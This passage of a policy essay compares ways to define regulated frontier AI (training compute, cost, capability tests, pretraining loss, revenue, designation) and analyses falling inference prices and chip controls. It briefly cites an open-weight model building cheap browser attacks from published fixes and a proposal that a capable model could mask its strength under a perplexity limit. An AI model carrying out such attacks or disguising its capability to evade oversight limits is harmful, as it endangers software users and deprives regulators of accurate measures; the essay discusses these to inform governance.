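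Advocates of overseeing the largest developers should mostly prefer to raise the compute threshold, because they expect new dangers to come from the largest models and accept that older capabilities will spread. Heim and Koessler are more cautious and would lower the threshold if attackers became more numerous or society adapted too slowly, but raise it if experience showed that models of a given size were harmless. They also see cheaper chips as a possible reason to raise it, because more developers with little money for compliance would otherwise exceed it.

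If the threshold stays where it is, more models will cross it. Epoch AI projects around 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, and over 200 by the start of 2030. A regulator may still learn something useful from examining 200 models, but the threshold will no longer single out a few companies.

### Does the price of closed models reduce the threat from open ones?

Tabarrok thinks falling prices at the frontier shrink the threat from open models, which is a different reason to worry less about spread. If most users stay with the frontier companies, a government that oversees those companies will also oversee most use of AI.

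Tabarrok makes the point in a short blog post and doesn't explain what the threat is. It seems plausible as a claim about business. Stewart reports Epoch's estimate that six leading Chinese AI companies, in an industry that publishes many of its models' weights, together earn about $11 billion a year from AI. OpenAI and Anthropic together earn about $105 billion. But revenue understates how widely people use open-weight models, since anyone can run one without paying its developer.

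The argument is much weaker for misuse, because attackers, unlike ordinary customers, care about more than price and quality. They also want a model that will not refuse, and they want to avoid a provider that can read their requests and close their account. A closed model at half the price would not have prevented GLM 5.3's $1,000 attacks on Firefox.

Cheap closed models could reduce misuse indirectly. Casual wrongdoers may use whatever service they already have, where the provider can catch them. Open-weight developers who lose customers will also have less money to train their next model, but they may publish its weights to attract attention. It is unclear which effect is larger, so Tabarrok's point adds little to the case for oversight, except that the leading companies are likely to keep most of the paying market.

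### Controlling chips

Governments can also act on the chips themselves. Sastry and colleagues consider chips easy to control for much the same reasons as Barnett and Scher: officials can detect and count them, and few companies make them. They add that a seller can withhold a physical object from a buyer much more easily than a file.

The paper describes several ways to use this control, though its authors disagree about which are desirable. An international registry could record who owns AI chips, and cloud companies could report large training runs. Hardware could require several parties to approve a risky run before it starts. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power, and they recommend exempting small-scale computing. This exemption makes the controls more acceptable, but it also prevents them from reaching an attacker who needs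 only a few chips.

Chips limit what an actor can train and how many copies of a finished model it can run. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) explains how Epoch estimated the second limit for the whole world. High-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, is the bottleneck in production, so Epoch used projected memory shipments for 2025 through 2027 to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be made. It then multiplied that figure by the number of agents one such chip can run at once, counting each continuously running session of a model as one agent.

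Epoch's upper figure, 1.9 billion agents, is for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheap Chinese model. Running day and night, the 30 to 170 million frontier agents would supply as many working hours as about 140 to 700 million full-time employees. The true numbers will be lower at first, because data centres take time to build and companies will use some of the chips for training. Dividing the estimate by an actor's share of the chips gives a rough idea of what that actor could run:

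| Share of chips shipped 2025–27 | Frontier agents at once | Agents at once on DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30–170 million | 1.9 billion |
| One tenth | 3–17 million | 190 million |
| One thousandth | 30,000–170,000 | 1.9 million |
| One millionth | 30–170 | 1,900 |

### How falling costs weaken a limit on chips

The number of tasks that an actor can complete in a day is

tasks = K × s / w

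where K is the number of chips, s is the amount of computing each chip delivers in a day, and w is the amount of computing that one task needs. Export controls and similar measures act on K. If better models cut w fivefold in a year, an actor with the same chips can do five times as many tasks. To hold the actor to the original number, a government would have to take away four fifths of its chips, and do so again the next year.

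The 13-fold fall in price overstates this effect. Part of the fall comes from cheaper chips and probably from thinner profit margins, neither of which changes how much computing a task needs. A limit on the number of chips therefore weakens more slowly than prices fall.

Better hardware also weakens the limit, because it raises s. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold while its raw computing capacity, counted in 8-bit operations, grew 2.6-fold. The two differ because running agents also depends on memory and on how quickly chips exchange data, both of which Epoch AI includes in its Inference Performance Index. A government that counted only operations would have missed a gain of almost 1.8-fold that year.

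Computing power still limits countries, but mostly relative to one another. If two countries can run the same models and one has seven times as many chips, it can run about seven times as many agents, however cheap each agent becomes. Stewart and colleagues report that about 10% of global AI compute since 2022 has gone to China and 72% to the United States, roughly seven times as much. The gap between the largest sites is even wider. Epoch estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This kind of advantage matters when two sides compete on volume, such as when both search the same software for flaws, and when they run the newest models, which need the most computing per task.

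A relative advantage does not help when a fixed amount of work is enough to do harm. Chip controls could not plausibly stop an attacker from getting the computing power for a $1,000 attack on Firefox, because the attacker can rent it. They could still make it hard to run a hundred thousand such attacks at once. Heim and Koessler would make this harder by requiring large cloud companies to check who their customers are, which would affect only a handful of firms.

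Demand for AI may further limit access to chips for a while. Stewart reported in June 2026 that, by an Epoch estimate, demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply, so anyone who wants large numbers of chips has to outbid businesses.

Smuggling weakens this limit. Between April 2024 and June 2025, according to figures Stewart cites, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The servers cost $80,000 to $150,000 each, so the unexplained $3.2 billion would buy roughly 21,000 to 40,000. Epoch says the mismatch does not prove smuggling. Even if it were all smuggling, China would remain far behind the United States in total compute, but the servers would be enough for many smaller projects.

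### When the leaders' advantage does not protect anyone

Once a criminal's model can break into a hospital's network, a leading developer's next advance helps the hospital only if someone uses it for defence. Pilz and colleagues argue that leading companies can do this, for example by finding flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Even when the leaders' models are no better than anyone else's, the leaders can run more copies and so search more code.

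The Firefox test shows a weakness in this reply. GLM 5.3 built its attacks from published security fixes, so the defence already existed. A stronger defensive model might have found the flaws earlier, but it would also have produced more fixes for attackers to study. Delivering updates faster would have helped more. The reply is stronger for software that updates quickly. The same researchers could not reproduce the attack on the Chrome browser, although they think a stronger model or better prompting might succeed.

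Some fields favour the attacker whatever capabilities the defender has. Pilz and colleagues cite a review of military technologies which found that the balance varied widely, with missiles, for instance, probably favouring attack. They fear that biology is similar. They propose that governments identify such capabilities early and restrict their spread, and only oversight of the first developers could give enough notice to do this. But if there is no defence to prepare, governments would also have to stop later developers from releasing equivalent models, or the warning period would only delay the danger.

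A filter based on compute will also miss some biological models. Heim and Koessler say that specialised biological tools need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models and depend more on the quality of their data. They are unsure whether a compute threshold makes sense for such tools, because a threshold low enough to include them would cover a very large number of developers.

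Released weights are the hardest problem, because no government can recall them. Oversight can work only if it reaches the developer before release. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind GLM 5.3, is as easy to identify as any American laboratory, but an American rule for American developers would not have applied to its decision to publish. The United States could try to limit Z.ai's access to chips or seek an agreement with China.

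Once a capability is good enough to do harm, the best open-weight model may pose the greatest danger to the public, even if closed models are far ahead of it. Its developer may have trained it with much less compute than the leaders use. If regulators raise the compute threshold 5-fold a year to keep up with the frontier, it could cover every leading closed model but not the best open-weight one.

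## The case for regulating by something other than training compute

A FLOP threshold is based on how much computation was used to train a model, so regulators have to guess what the model can do. Critics think this guess has become too unreliable to determine who has legal duties, wherever the threshold is set.

Hooker (2024), then working at the AI company Cohere, argues in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly. The essay connects this to an old dispute in computer science about whether bigger is always better. If better data and methods can substitute for size, a small model trained next year may outperform a large one trained this year, and a fixed FLOP threshold would sort models partly by when they were trained.

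A threshold may also encourage the efficiency gains that undermine it. The Hyperdimensional newsletter essay *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* points out that startups, academics and most Chinese companies already have to use compute efficiently because they have little of it. A threshold gives the largest companies a reason to do the same, since a model that needs less compute may escape extra scrutiny.

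Reasoning models have strengthened the critics' case. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training behind OpenAI's o1 probably took less than a tenth of the compute used to pre-train GPT-4o, yet it greatly improved the model's results. A law that adds up the compute from both stages counts every operation equally, even if an operation in the later stage adds far more capability.

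In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, used no more than 10^26 FLOP. The company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. A commenter there noted that the largest Claude models may still have used more. But California's law sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP, so some of the best models on the market probably fall below it.

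### A definition that moves with the frontier

*AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, published in August 2026 by the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, argues that current legal definitions of frontier AI have no strong technical basis. The threshold of 10^26 operations comes from a 2023 US executive order, when no model on the market had reached it. Developers can now distil a large model into a smaller one or prune its least important parts, so two models with similar abilities can face different rules.

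The Center proposes that Congress direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests AI models, to write a "dynamic definition" in consultation with the private sector. The definition would be based on capabilities relevant to the risks that frontier laws address, mainly mass casualties or billions of dollars in damage. CAISI would also set up a process for updating the definition regularly, and the tests and passing scores would be decided through that process.

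The Center's proposal wants the definition to follow dangerous capabilities and the category to stay small, but falling costs bring these aims into conflict. Once a dangerous capability is cheap, a definition tied to it may cover hundreds of developers. Keeping the category to a few would then leave out most of those who have the capability. CAISI would have to decide which aim matters more.

### Protection for small models

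In June 2026 Joshua Achiam and Yo Shavit, who had both worked at OpenAI, disagreed about thresholds on training FLOP. Achiam argued against them, while Shavit defended them as protection for small models.

A compute threshold does protect small developers. A university group that plans a run of 10^23 FLOP can see at once that a threshold of 10^26 does not apply to it. If the law used a capability test, the group might have to pay for tests just to show that it was exempt. The protection also depends on where the threshold is set. David Sacks, a former White House adviser, complained in a report by EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), that a lower threshold would burden smaller developers.

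But the exemption is safe only while small models are fairly harmless, so better training methods make the same protection riskier each year.

### Thresholds in dollars

A law can also set its threshold by the dollar cost of training compute. Suppose that each year chips deliver h times as many operations per dollar as the year before, and better methods make each operation a times as productive. After t years, a model just below a fixed FLOP threshold is as good as one that would have needed a^t times as much compute at the start. A model just below a fixed dollar threshold also benefits from cheaper chips, so it is as good as one that would have needed (a × h)^t times as much.

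A dollar threshold therefore exempts more capability than a FLOP threshold does, but it better protects developers with little money. As chips get cheaper, more of these developers cross a FLOP threshold, whereas the budget needed to cross a dollar threshold doesn't change.

California's failed bill SB 1047 shows how much the wording matters. An early version covered models trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, or expected to be about as capable as a model trained with that much compute in 2024. Developers therefore could not have avoided the rules by training an equally capable model with less compute. A later version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a compute cost above $100 million, so as chips became cheaper, even some models above 10^26 FLOP would have been exempt. Mowshowitz, in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, objected that the change would make the bill weaker over time,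 when it would previously have grown stronger.

### Testing what a model can do

A capability test shows directly whether a model can, for example, build a working attack on a browser. A pass still means the same thing when algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, but more developers can then build a model that passes. A rule based on such tests could therefore end up covering small firms and perhaps individuals, which Bernardi and colleagues thought would be unenforceable.

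Regulators would also need good tests. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), a proposal by Ramiah and colleagues for a global "pause button", rejects capability tests as the main trigger because they cannot find failures that nobody has thought to test for. General benchmarks can also miss dangers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that a system trained on certain kinds of data might be dangerous in one field while scoring poorly overall.

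Capability tests are not completely protected from falling costs, because their results also depend on how much the tester spends. A law would need to fix a budget for each task, and as computing gets cheaper, that budget will buy more attempts or longer reasoning. A model that fails at $1,000 per task this year might pass at the same price next year, even with unchanged weights.

A single number that developers already track would be simpler. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies use pretraining loss to compare their models and set shared safety limits. If a model gives probability p_i to the word piece that actually comes next at position i in a text of N pieces, its loss is

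L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p_i

and its perplexity is e^L. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely pieces. Pachocki meant the measure for limits that companies would agree not to cross yet, but a law could use the same number as a trigger.

Loss measures what training achieved, so it reflects improvements in training efficiency. A staff member at the testing organisation METR considered loss a better measure than compute for that reason, though perhaps not exactly the right one (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

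However, Anthropic's chief science officer notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. That stage can have a large effect. GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports capability scores of 127 for GPT-4o and 149 for o3. Anthropic worries that a limit on loss would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems.

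Companies could also manipulate a model's perplexity score. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that an extremely capable model could work without the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so look weaker than it was. They still think a limit on perplexity would do some good as part of a larger scheme.

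### Revenue and research spending

Falling AI costs do not weaken a revenue threshold, because a company with $500 million in annual sales is large however little it costs to train a model. Its accounts are also easier to check than its models. But revenue only measures sales, so the threshold would miss a military laboratory or a startup that has raised $2 billion and sells nothing. It could also miss a developer that gives its weights away, which may earn little from a model that millions of people use.

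These gaps widen as training gets cheaper, because developers below the revenue threshold can build better models. *California SB 53* (2025) states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future and may require more legislation.

A threshold on research spending would cover the startup with $2 billion and no sales, but it would still miss a small team that distils someone else's model. It would also lead to disputes over accounting, because a company that works on both chips and AI could assign many of its engineers to either. And a fixed research budget buys more capability each year, so increasingly capable models would fall below this threshold, much as they would with one on training costs.

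### Distance from the leaders

A law could define the frontier by comparison with the best models, so nobody would have to revise a threshold when the frontier moves. *Frontier AI Auditing* includes general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the state of the art on a broad set of benchmarks.

Comparing models by training compute instead would also keep the group fairly small. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that 103 to 306 models will exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. A threshold covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far would capture 14 to 16 new models a year, according to the paper's median forecast.

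A rule covering models that perform within a year of the frontier could include models that a FLOP threshold rising with the frontier would miss. The best open-weight model lags the frontier by 6 to 7 months in cyber capabilities. If it lags by about as much in general ability, the rule would cover it even if its developer used far less compute than the leaders.

Under a relative definition, though, a capability that brings a developer under the rules in 2026 may bring no duties in 2028, when many more people have it. The definition is therefore suited to discovering new dangers but does little about old ones. It also leaves developers near the threshold unsure whether the rules will cover them, because that depends on what rivals release.

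### Counting inference

*Beyond Training* (2026) finds that existing compute thresholds impose duties on training but not on inference. This leaves a gap because developers can use more inference compute to make up for less training compute. In the paper's example, a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in a single pass may need only 10^24 if the model makes repeated attempts or reasons for longer.

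*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes a combined measure, the weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute:

score = w₁ × log(training compute) + w₂ × log(inference compute)

Suppose the weights are equal and the logarithms are to base 10. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP that uses 10^12 operations per answer scores 26 + 12 = 38. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that uses 10^14 operations per answer also scores 38. By this measure, the two models are equally capable, but a training threshold of 10^25 FLOP would cover only the first.

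A threshold that combines training and inference compute is hard to set because inference compute depends on the user as well as the model. Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it for a second or a week, so the law would have to assume some maximum amount of use. The right weighting of the two kinds of compute would also differ between tasks and change as methods improve. Better algorithms would make this threshold less effective too, since they reduce the operations needed for both training and use.

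### Designation by a regulator

An official could name the models or companies that have to comply. The EU AI Act already lets the European Commission designate models that fall below its compute threshold. Designation can cover a distilled model, a biological tool or a state-backed developer that other tests miss, and it becomes less effective only if the regulator fails to keep the list up to date.

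It also requires a regulator who knows the model exists and can defend the decision in court. Developers may reasonably dislike a rule if they cannot predict what it will cover. According to a California Assembly analysis, SB 53 was narrowed to meet opponents' concerns, partly by removing the Attorney General's power to adjust the definition.

A law could avoid the choice by covering all AI companies. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes recommendations, published by California in November 2026, for the state to set baseline standards for every AI company. Developers could not escape such standards by using less compute. But standards strict enough for frontier models would be far too heavy for most companies, so regulators would probably still need a threshold for the heavier duties.

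### How the tests compare

| What the law counts | Effect of falling costs | What it tends to miss | Known before training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training FLOP | Erodes as algorithms improve | Efficient, distilled and specialised models | Yes |
| Training cost | Erodes as algorithms and chips improve | The same models, at higher capability | Mostly |
| Measured capability | Keeps its meaning but covers more developers | Dangers without a good test | No |
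| Pretraining loss | Keeps its meaning but covers more developers | Gains from later training | Roughly |
| Revenue | Does not erode | Small, new and state-backed developers | Yes |
| Research spending | Erodes as research buys more | Small teams that build on others' models | Yes |
| Distance from leaders | Moves with the frontier | Older capabilities that are still harmful | No |
| Training plus inference | Erodes as algorithms improve | Heavier use than the law assumes | Only in part |
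| Designation | Depends on the regulator's speed | Models unknown to the regulator | No |

### The defenders' reply

The last column contains most of the case for keeping compute, and California law treats it as important. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* requires the department, when it recommends changes to the state's definitions, to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify the result. FLOP and revenue do fairly well on all three, while capability does badly on the first and often on the second.

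Compute thresholds also apply rarely. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that the few companies capable of frontier training runs can carry them out only once or twice a year. The lack of a natural boundary at 10^26 does not necessarily make a threshold there unworkable. LawAI, a legal research institute, observes that most characteristics vary continuously and that governments in every other field draw lines anyway.

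Heim and Koessler replied to Hooker in 2024. They accepted that the essay identified some real challenges but said it lacked nuance about what thresholds are for. This is a good answer to the complaint that compute is a crude measure of risk, because a filter can be crude if better tests follow. It is less convincing on efficient models, because any that the filter misses never undergo those tests.

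How easily a compute figure can be disputed depends on who measures it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that regulation in the United States and the European Union has relied on figures reported by developers, with no independent technical means of checking them. Software can distinguish AI training from other cloud computing work with 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against developers who try to hide their training. Chips that count their own operations securely would need 18 months to 4 years of development and another 4 years to become widespread. Until then, outsiders can check a developer's figure only roughly, which is probably enough to expose a tenfold misstatement but not to settle whether a model used 0.9 or 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

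### Using compute to select and capability to decide

Heim and Koessler propose pairing compute with a test of capability or with the number of users. Counting users would catch models that matter because so many people rely on them.

When a law tests both compute and revenue, its reach depends on whether a developer must meet both tests or only one. Most duties in SB 53 require both high compute and high revenue (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). This spares small companies, but it also means that most duties don't apply to an efficient model from a rich company or an enormous model from a company with low revenue. If meeting either test were enough, a developer would have to stay below both thresholds to avoid these duties, but the law would cover many more companies.

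The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is among the most advanced. Its developer can argue that it is less capable, and the Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold. The threshold lets regulators classify most models early and with little effort, and evidence about capability can correct mistakes in either direction.

Regulators can also use capability tests to set the compute threshold, and Ramiah and colleagues recommend using them to recalibrate it over time. If the smallest model to pass a test for a dangerous capability took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train, a regulator might set the threshold at 10^25 and lower it when a smaller model passes. This works only if someone tests models below the threshold, because otherwise the regulator wouldn't learn which dangerous models it had missed.

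Regulators can test open-weight models themselves. They can download the weights and run tests without the developer's help, however little compute went into training, and each test gets cheaper as the price of using models falls. A public agency could afford to test every notable release with trials like the $1,000 Firefox attacks. It would find a dangerous model only after the weights were public, so it could warn software makers but not prevent the release.

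## Does the 13-fold annual fall hold outside the benchmarks?

A public agency's $1,000 test or a criminal's $1,000 attack gets cheaper each year only if the price of real work falls along with the price of answering benchmark questions. Estimates of how fast the price of using AI falls range from 7% to about 97% a year, mostly because researchers have priced different things. Fairly solid evidence suggests that the lowest price of reaching a recent benchmark score falls roughly 5-fold a year or more. Nobody has yet measured this trend well for the kind of completed work an attacker would want.

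### The estimates on one scale

The estimates are easier to compare as natural logarithms. If a price falls r-fold in a year, it falls by ln r log points. Epoch's 13-fold fall is 2.56 log points, a 5-fold fall is 1.61 and a 7% fall is 0.07. When several causes contribute to a fall, their log points add up to the total, whereas their ratios would have to be multiplied.

Gundlach and colleagues collected old price lists of the testing firm Artificial Analysis from the Internet Archive, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied each model's lowest price per token by the number of tokens that Epoch AI had recorded it using on a benchmark, which gives the cost of running the benchmark once. They then kept only the models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, and fitted

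log(cost) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × t

where t is time in years and logit(score) is ln(score / (1 − score)), which stretches out differences near zero and near a perfect score. The coefficient β₂ shows how much the cost changes each year for models with the same score. It comes to a 5.3-fold fall on GPQA Diamond and an 11.7-fold fall on OTIS Mock AIME, which they round to 5- to 10-fold. Epoch's 13-fold lies inside their 90% interval for mathematics (5- to 26-fold) and just outside the one for science (2.4- to 11.5-fold), so the two studies are not far apart.

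SWE-bench Verified asks models to fix real software bugs and is the closest of the three benchmarks to an attacker's work. Its estimated price fall was 4.7-fold a year, but that estimate is based on 13 data points, and its interval runs from a price rise to a 32-fold fall.

Zhu measured AI prices with a matched-model index, a method statistical agencies often use, which follows each product's own price from month to month. The index fell only 0.07 log points a year, because AI companies mostly leave the price of an existing model alone and release a better one at a similar price.

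Zhu therefore also built a hedonic index, which estimates what the market charges for quality and tracks the price at constant quality. Zhu condensed 4,605 benchmark scores into one capability number, θ, for each model, and fitted

log(price) = α + β × θ + δ_t

where β shows how much more a more capable model costs, and δ_t is the price level in month t with capability held constant. From January 2025 to July 2026 that level fell 0.51 log points a year, or 1.7-fold (95% interval 0.11 to 0.89). The average posted price actually rose slightly over those months. All of the decline comes from better models selling at about the same price.

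These figures come from a revision in November 2026. The first version, from August, found that prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or 2.1-fold, but that the price per completed task did not fall. Zhu now attributes the faster rate to a change of data source in the final month, and has withdrawn the result on completed tasks because the data do not establish it. So there is no longer good evidence that the price of a completed task has stopped falling. But at the revised rate, the cost of an attack like the one on HAWK would take nine years to fall from $100,000 to $1,000, rather than 6.3.

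The fastest estimated fall comes from CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, an August 2026 blog post by Benjamin Dichter, whose company makes software for neuroscience data. Dichter looked for the lowest cost per task at a given level of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of nine evaluations in which multi-step agent tasks count for 34%. Reaching one level cost $1.22 per task in February 2026 and $0.022 in August, a 56-fold fall in under six months. Dichter puts the fall over a full year at about 30-fold. Like the 725-fold example, the 56-fold figure compares two dates for one level, so it deserves less weight than a fitted trend.

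Dichter does describe a real job, in which the company wanted a model to read about 10,000 scientific papers and judge whether each had reused certain datasets. One pass through all the papers cost a little over $100 in August. Dichter calculates that it would have cost several thousand dollars at March prices for a model of the same capability.

| Estimate | What it prices | Period | Log points a year | Fall per year |
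|---|---|---|---|---|
| CatalystNeuro | Cheapest cost per task at a fixed index level | Year to August 2026 | 3.4 | 30-fold |
| Roodman and Bye | Cheapest cost per question at a fixed score | 2021–2026 | 2.56 | 13-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running a benchmark, at equal score | April 2024–November 2025 | 1.6–2.3 | 5- to 10-fold |
| Zhu, hedonic | Posted price per token, at equal capability | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.51 | 1.7-fold |
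| Zhu, matched models | Posted price per token, same model | January 2025–July 2026 | 0.07 | 1.07-fold |

### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the gap between Epoch's and Zhu's estimates comes from which prices they measure. Epoch uses the price of the cheapest adequate model, which is what a well-informed buyer would choose. Zhu's index gives every listing equal weight, including models that hardly anyone buys. For the 56 models with usage data in 2025, Zhu found that weighting by usage raised the annual fall from 1.94 log points to 3.07, or from 7-fold to about 21-fold. These models come from one marketplace, and Zhu used a different estimator for them, so the result is not directly comparable with the 0.51. Still, it suggests that buyers move to the models where capability is getting cheaper fastest.

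The difference shows up even between two studies that both took prices from Artificial Analysis. Zhu's index did not fall from January to July 2026, while CatalystNeuro found a 56-fold fall at one level between February and August. GPT-5.6 Luna, the very cheap model in Epoch's 725-fold example, came out in July, so Zhu's window may miss its effect. Someone who wants to misuse a capability needs only the cheapest way to get it, so Zhu's low average is not much reassurance.

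Some of the gap remains even when buyers choose the cheapest model. Zhu also tracked the lowest price per token among models above a fixed level of capability. That price fell by 0.46 log points a year for models above the median of January 2025, and by 0.84 for models above the 75th percentile. Both are far below 2.56, the equivalent of a 13-fold fall.

Some of what remains probably comes from measuring the price per token instead of the cost per answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), a newsletter article by Jean-Stanislas Denain, gives an example from FrontierMath. OpenAI's o4-mini used roughly 43 million output tokens to score about 27% in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used about 5 million to reach that score in December. The cost fell about threefold while the number of tokens fell almost ninefold, so each token from the newer model must have cost nearly three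 times as much.

Zhu tried to correct for this by multiplying each model's price by the number of tokens it needs to finish a fixed set of tasks. But Artificial Analysis had measured those token counts only once, in July or August 2026, so Zhu had to apply them to every earlier month. Depending on the method, the series rose by 0.79 or 0.31 log points a year or fell by 0.48, and the intervals all include zero. The series cover only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier, and Zhu says they cannot test Epoch's result.

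Another reason is that the performance levels differ in age. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest group and 1.7-fold in the lowest. This fits Epoch's finding that a level gets cheaper fastest when it is new. An average over the whole market includes many weak models whose prices have little further to fall. A newly dangerous capability would start at a level where prices are falling fast.

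Leaked test questions could make all these declines look steeper than they are. If a benchmark's questions get into the training data, a small, cheap model can score well without the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. Zhu looked for signs of this in the benchmarks that link older models with newer ones. Of the nine that could be tested, six worked differently for models released in different years. Leaked questions would cause such differences, but other changes between model generations could too.

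Zhu recomputed the index without the six suspect benchmarks. The ranking of the models hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.998, but the annual fall shrank from 0.75 log points to 0.35 under one method of handling measurement error and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. Under the paper's main method it shrank from 0.51 to 0.34, but the estimates are too uncertain to establish that change. The index depends on the distances between models as well as their order, and removing the benchmarks changed those distances.

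Epoch's method only checks whether a model reaches a given score, so errors in distance don't affect it in the same way, but a cheap model that passed because it had already seen the questions would. Denain has a related worry, that distilled models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other uses and seem more brittle overall. An attacker who chose the cheapest model with a given score might find that it fails at unfamiliar work.

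### Why the newest models cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues explain how reaching a given score can get cheaper every year while running the record-holding model gets 3 to 18 times more expensive. Suppose inference becomes 10 times cheaper, but beating the old record takes 100 times as much of it. The new record then costs 10 times as much as the old one did, even though matching the old one now costs a tenth as much.

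AI progress depends on this extra spending more in some subjects than in others. On GPQA Diamond, holding cost fixed roughly halves the measured rate of improvement. It makes less difference in mathematics and software engineering. In the mathematics data, models costing 10 cents performed about as well as models costing a dollar had three months earlier.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks heavy spending on inference will become a lasting feature of AI. Ord (2025) argues in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that reinforcement learning improves models mostly by teaching them to make good use of longer chains of reasoning. His evidence includes two charts OpenAI published with its o1 model. On a mathematics competition, 100 times as much inference raised the score from about 20% to about 80%. The same increase in reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to about 66%, roughly half as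 far. Matching the gain from inference would therefore take two successive 100-fold increases in reinforcement learning, or 10,000 times as much.

If that is right, developers will have to get most further gains from inference, which costs money every time a model is used. According to a summary of another of Ord's essays in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, the dollar cost of AI agents may be growing even faster than the length of the tasks they can do.

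Denain agrees that a newly possible task may be expensive but doubts that it stays expensive. Ord's related analysis of agent costs used models that were the best available at release, so it could not show how the price of the same work changed afterwards. Developers later train smaller models on the reasoning of larger ones, produce each token with less computing, and teach models to reason more briefly. Chips also improve. Denain estimates very roughly that these changes together cut the cost of a fixed capability 5- to 10-fold a year. At the 10-fold rate, a programming job that costs $50,000 when AI first manages it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 after two years.

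Denain is also sceptical of the 10,000-fold figure, because OpenAI's charts had few points and OpenAI had removed the numbers from the horizontal axes. In a separate, smaller-scale study, one method of reinforcement learning improved scores more than twice as fast as another for the same increase in compute, so better methods may already have made the figure out of date. But Denain expects limits to what better training can achieve, because a model below a certain size may be too small to work well as a general agent.

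Ord and Denain can both be right, because Ord's argument is mostly about a capability's starting price and Denain's is mostly about how fast that price falls. If a dangerous task needs 100 times as much inference as expected, it becomes affordable on any given budget two years later if costs fall 10-fold a year, and 2.9 years later if they fall 5-fold. Ord argues in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025) that rapid growth in inference during use would somewhat reduce the importance of open-weight models, presumably because free weights are of limited use to someone who cannot afford to run them. That would probably offer some protection, but only until costs fell far enough.

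### What makes the price fall

Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models separately to distinguish technical progress from changes in profit margins. Any company can host such a model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of running it. The price of the best-value open models fell about 4.6-fold a year on science questions and 4.7-fold on mathematics. Chips get an estimated 30% cheaper each year for the same performance. Adjusting for this leaves a fall of a little over 3-fold a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including better training data and distillation.

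In a newer estimate, Epoch AI found that chip performance per dollar improved 1.49-fold a year, with a 90% interval of 1.36 to 1.66. The estimate is based on the purchase prices and theoretical top speeds of chips bought from 2023 to 2025. Performance per dollar rose only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over the market.

Of the 2.56 log points in Epoch's total, chips account for roughly 0.40 and algorithms for roughly 1.10. That leaves about 1.1, or a 2.9-fold fall a year. Thinner profit margins, tougher competition, and any faster progress on small models by closed developers than by open ones could each explain part of it.

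The breakdown is only illustrative, because it takes the total from one study and the parts from others that cover different periods and use different methods. The 90% interval for algorithms on science questions runs from 1.5- to 6.8-fold, so the remainder could be between 1.3- and 5.7-fold. The remainder is also smaller when calculated within a single dataset. Dividing Gundlach and colleagues' rates for all models by their rates for open models gives 1.2-fold on science and 2.5-fold on mathematics.

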